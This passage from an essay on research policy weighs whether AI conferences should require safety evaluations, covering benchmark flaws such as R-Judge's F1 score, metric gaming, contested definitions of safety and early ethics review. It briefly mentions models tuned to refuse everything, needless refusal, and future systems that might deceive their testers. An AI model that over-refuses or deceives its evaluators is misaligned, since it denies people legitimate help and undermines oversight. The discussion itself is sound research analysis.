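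Such a rule need not require much computing. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on advanced chips to test 53 models on 56 benchmarks, an average of about 20 hours per model. The average is higher for the models they ran themselves, because some of the 53 were closed models that ran on companies' own machines. But the students would need to test only two models on a few benchmarks, which takes little computing compared with training a language model.

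### Reviewers who cannot judge the answer

Few reviewers know safety well, and a numerical score can mislead them as easily as an essay can. R-Judge is a benchmark in which a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would be right 52.7% of the time and catch every unsafe record, giving it an F1 of 0.69 (2 × 0.527 / 1.527). Wang and colleagues found that this score beats five of the 21 models they tested. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the 21 at recognising safe records, scored only 0.70.

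A reviewer who saw a score of 0.69 in a paper would have no reason to suspect that the method was useless. However, one expert is enough to discover this flaw, and a conference could then switch to a score that gives the same program 0.5, the result of guessing. If specialists choose the tests and publish the results of such trivial strategies next to them, ordinary reviewers can check whether a paper's method does better. They still could not judge whether a good result on today's model means anything for a future one, and requiring a score would not help answer that question.

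### Tests that become targets

As with security tests, authors would tune their methods to any score that affected acceptance. One forum user proposed that papers on new models should include a section on safety measures, but listed this tuning among the drawbacks and warned that such sections might often have no real content.

The studies of benchmarks suggest a partial remedy. Desai and colleagues found that models with high scores for refusing dangerous requests tend to do badly on tests of needless refusal. If a conference required both scores, authors could not look good by making a model refuse everything. The conference could also ask for the scores without setting a pass mark, which would remove most of the reason to cheat. Authors would still prefer to publish flattering numbers, and a paper that reported a serious loss of safety could still be published. That may be acceptable,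 because other researchers would at least know about the loss before they adopted the method.

### Whose idea of safety

The hardest objection to answer is that a universal rule would make one disputed idea of safety compulsory. When Hendrycks collected comments on his list of research problems, well-informed readers often gave him opposite advice. Some thought certain alignment problems were unimportant, while others thought the same ones were the most critical. Ren and colleagues call alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research in machine learning, and they conclude that the usual benchmarks for scalable oversight measure capability. Many safety researchers regard scalable oversight as central, so a conference that adopted Ren and colleagues' view would contradict a large part of the field.

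Ren and colleagues answer that measurement should replace verbal argument. Measurement can show that a benchmark tracks capability, but not that the danger the benchmark was designed to address is unimportant. A problem that scale has solved so far might return in systems that can deceive their testers.

Existing benchmarks also cover some dangers much better than others. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, using a definition of safety that includes any harm from AI. They found that 170 test only for risks that researchers already know well, with triggers fixed in advance, and only two look for risks that nobody had anticipated. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, so most of the others can count helping with a rude joke as one failure, the same as helping with a weapon.

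A conference could let authors choose which safety test to report, so that no single idea of safety became official. But tests with the same name often give conflicting results, so authors could run several and report only the best one. Having authors choose from a short list that a committee revises each year would limit this selective reporting, as long as the committee included researchers with different views of safety.

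### Work that no conference reviews

A conference rule binds only the people who submit papers, and the companies with the most capable models publish much of their work themselves. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) notes that twelve leading companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Companies use many of the safety claims in these documents to justify releasing a model, and they can publish the documents without peer review.

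Nobody seems to have measured what share of these companies' research goes through peer review, so the reach of a conference rule is unknown. The rule would still affect them indirectly, because their staff submit papers and they use methods that academics publish. If the students reported that their training method weakened a model's refusals, a company could learn this before using the method. But the rule would not cover a company that found a similar method itself and kept it secret.

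The position paper proposes that NeurIPS require reproducible evidence for safety claims about the most advanced models, rather than a safety section in every paper. If publishing the test materials would be dangerous, authors would provide controlled access and claim less. This handles the conflict between openness and safety better than a blanket exemption, which would let authors make the most alarming or reassuring claims with the least evidence. The rule would still depend on companies wanting a NeurIPS paper enough to accept it.

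### Asking before the research begins

Researchers write a safety section after finishing the work, so they may discover too late that the project was a mistake. University ethics boards review studies earlier, but Deng and colleagues point out that these boards deliberately avoid judging how the findings might affect society, and that the law often requires this.

A group from several disciplines set up Stanford's Ethics and Society Review in 2020. Researchers who win a grant from a participating programme must complete the review before they receive the funds. They write a statement on the risks their project poses to society and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of academics from different fields reads the statement and works with the researchers to improve it.

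The team evaluated the first year with a large AI grant programme at the university. All the researchers who answered its survey would go through the review again, and 58% thought it had influenced the design of their project while the research was still under way. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%, and respondents may have been generous because the review had just released their funding. Nobody found comparable evidence of influence for the NeurIPS statements of 2020. The Stanford panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the involvement of affected people, harmful uses and unrepresentative data. Loss of control was not among its main themes.

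Providers of computing power could impose a similar condition. In January 2023, a US government task force recommended that reviewers consider effects on society when assessing researchers' applications to use a planned national resource for AI research.

Companies pay for their own research and computers, so outside funders have little influence over them. Deng and colleagues instead developed a guided template for company researchers, designing it with the 25 they had interviewed and 16 experts on impact assessment. The interviews also showed that how researchers deal with harm depends partly on their relationship with the teams that turn research into products.

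Fifteen interns at a large American technology company then tried the template for a week, and Deng and colleagues report both strengths and limitations. Interns are a reasonable group for testing whether a form is clear, but they have little power to change a project, and a week is too short to see whether any of them did. The template is also voluntary, whereas Stanford's researchers had to satisfy the panel to get funding.

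Early review has its own weakness for general-purpose research. When the students' supervisor applied for a grant to study efficient training, nobody could have known which method the students would find or how it would affect a model's safety training. A panel could have asked them to plan and budget for a safety test, but they could only have run it once they had a method.
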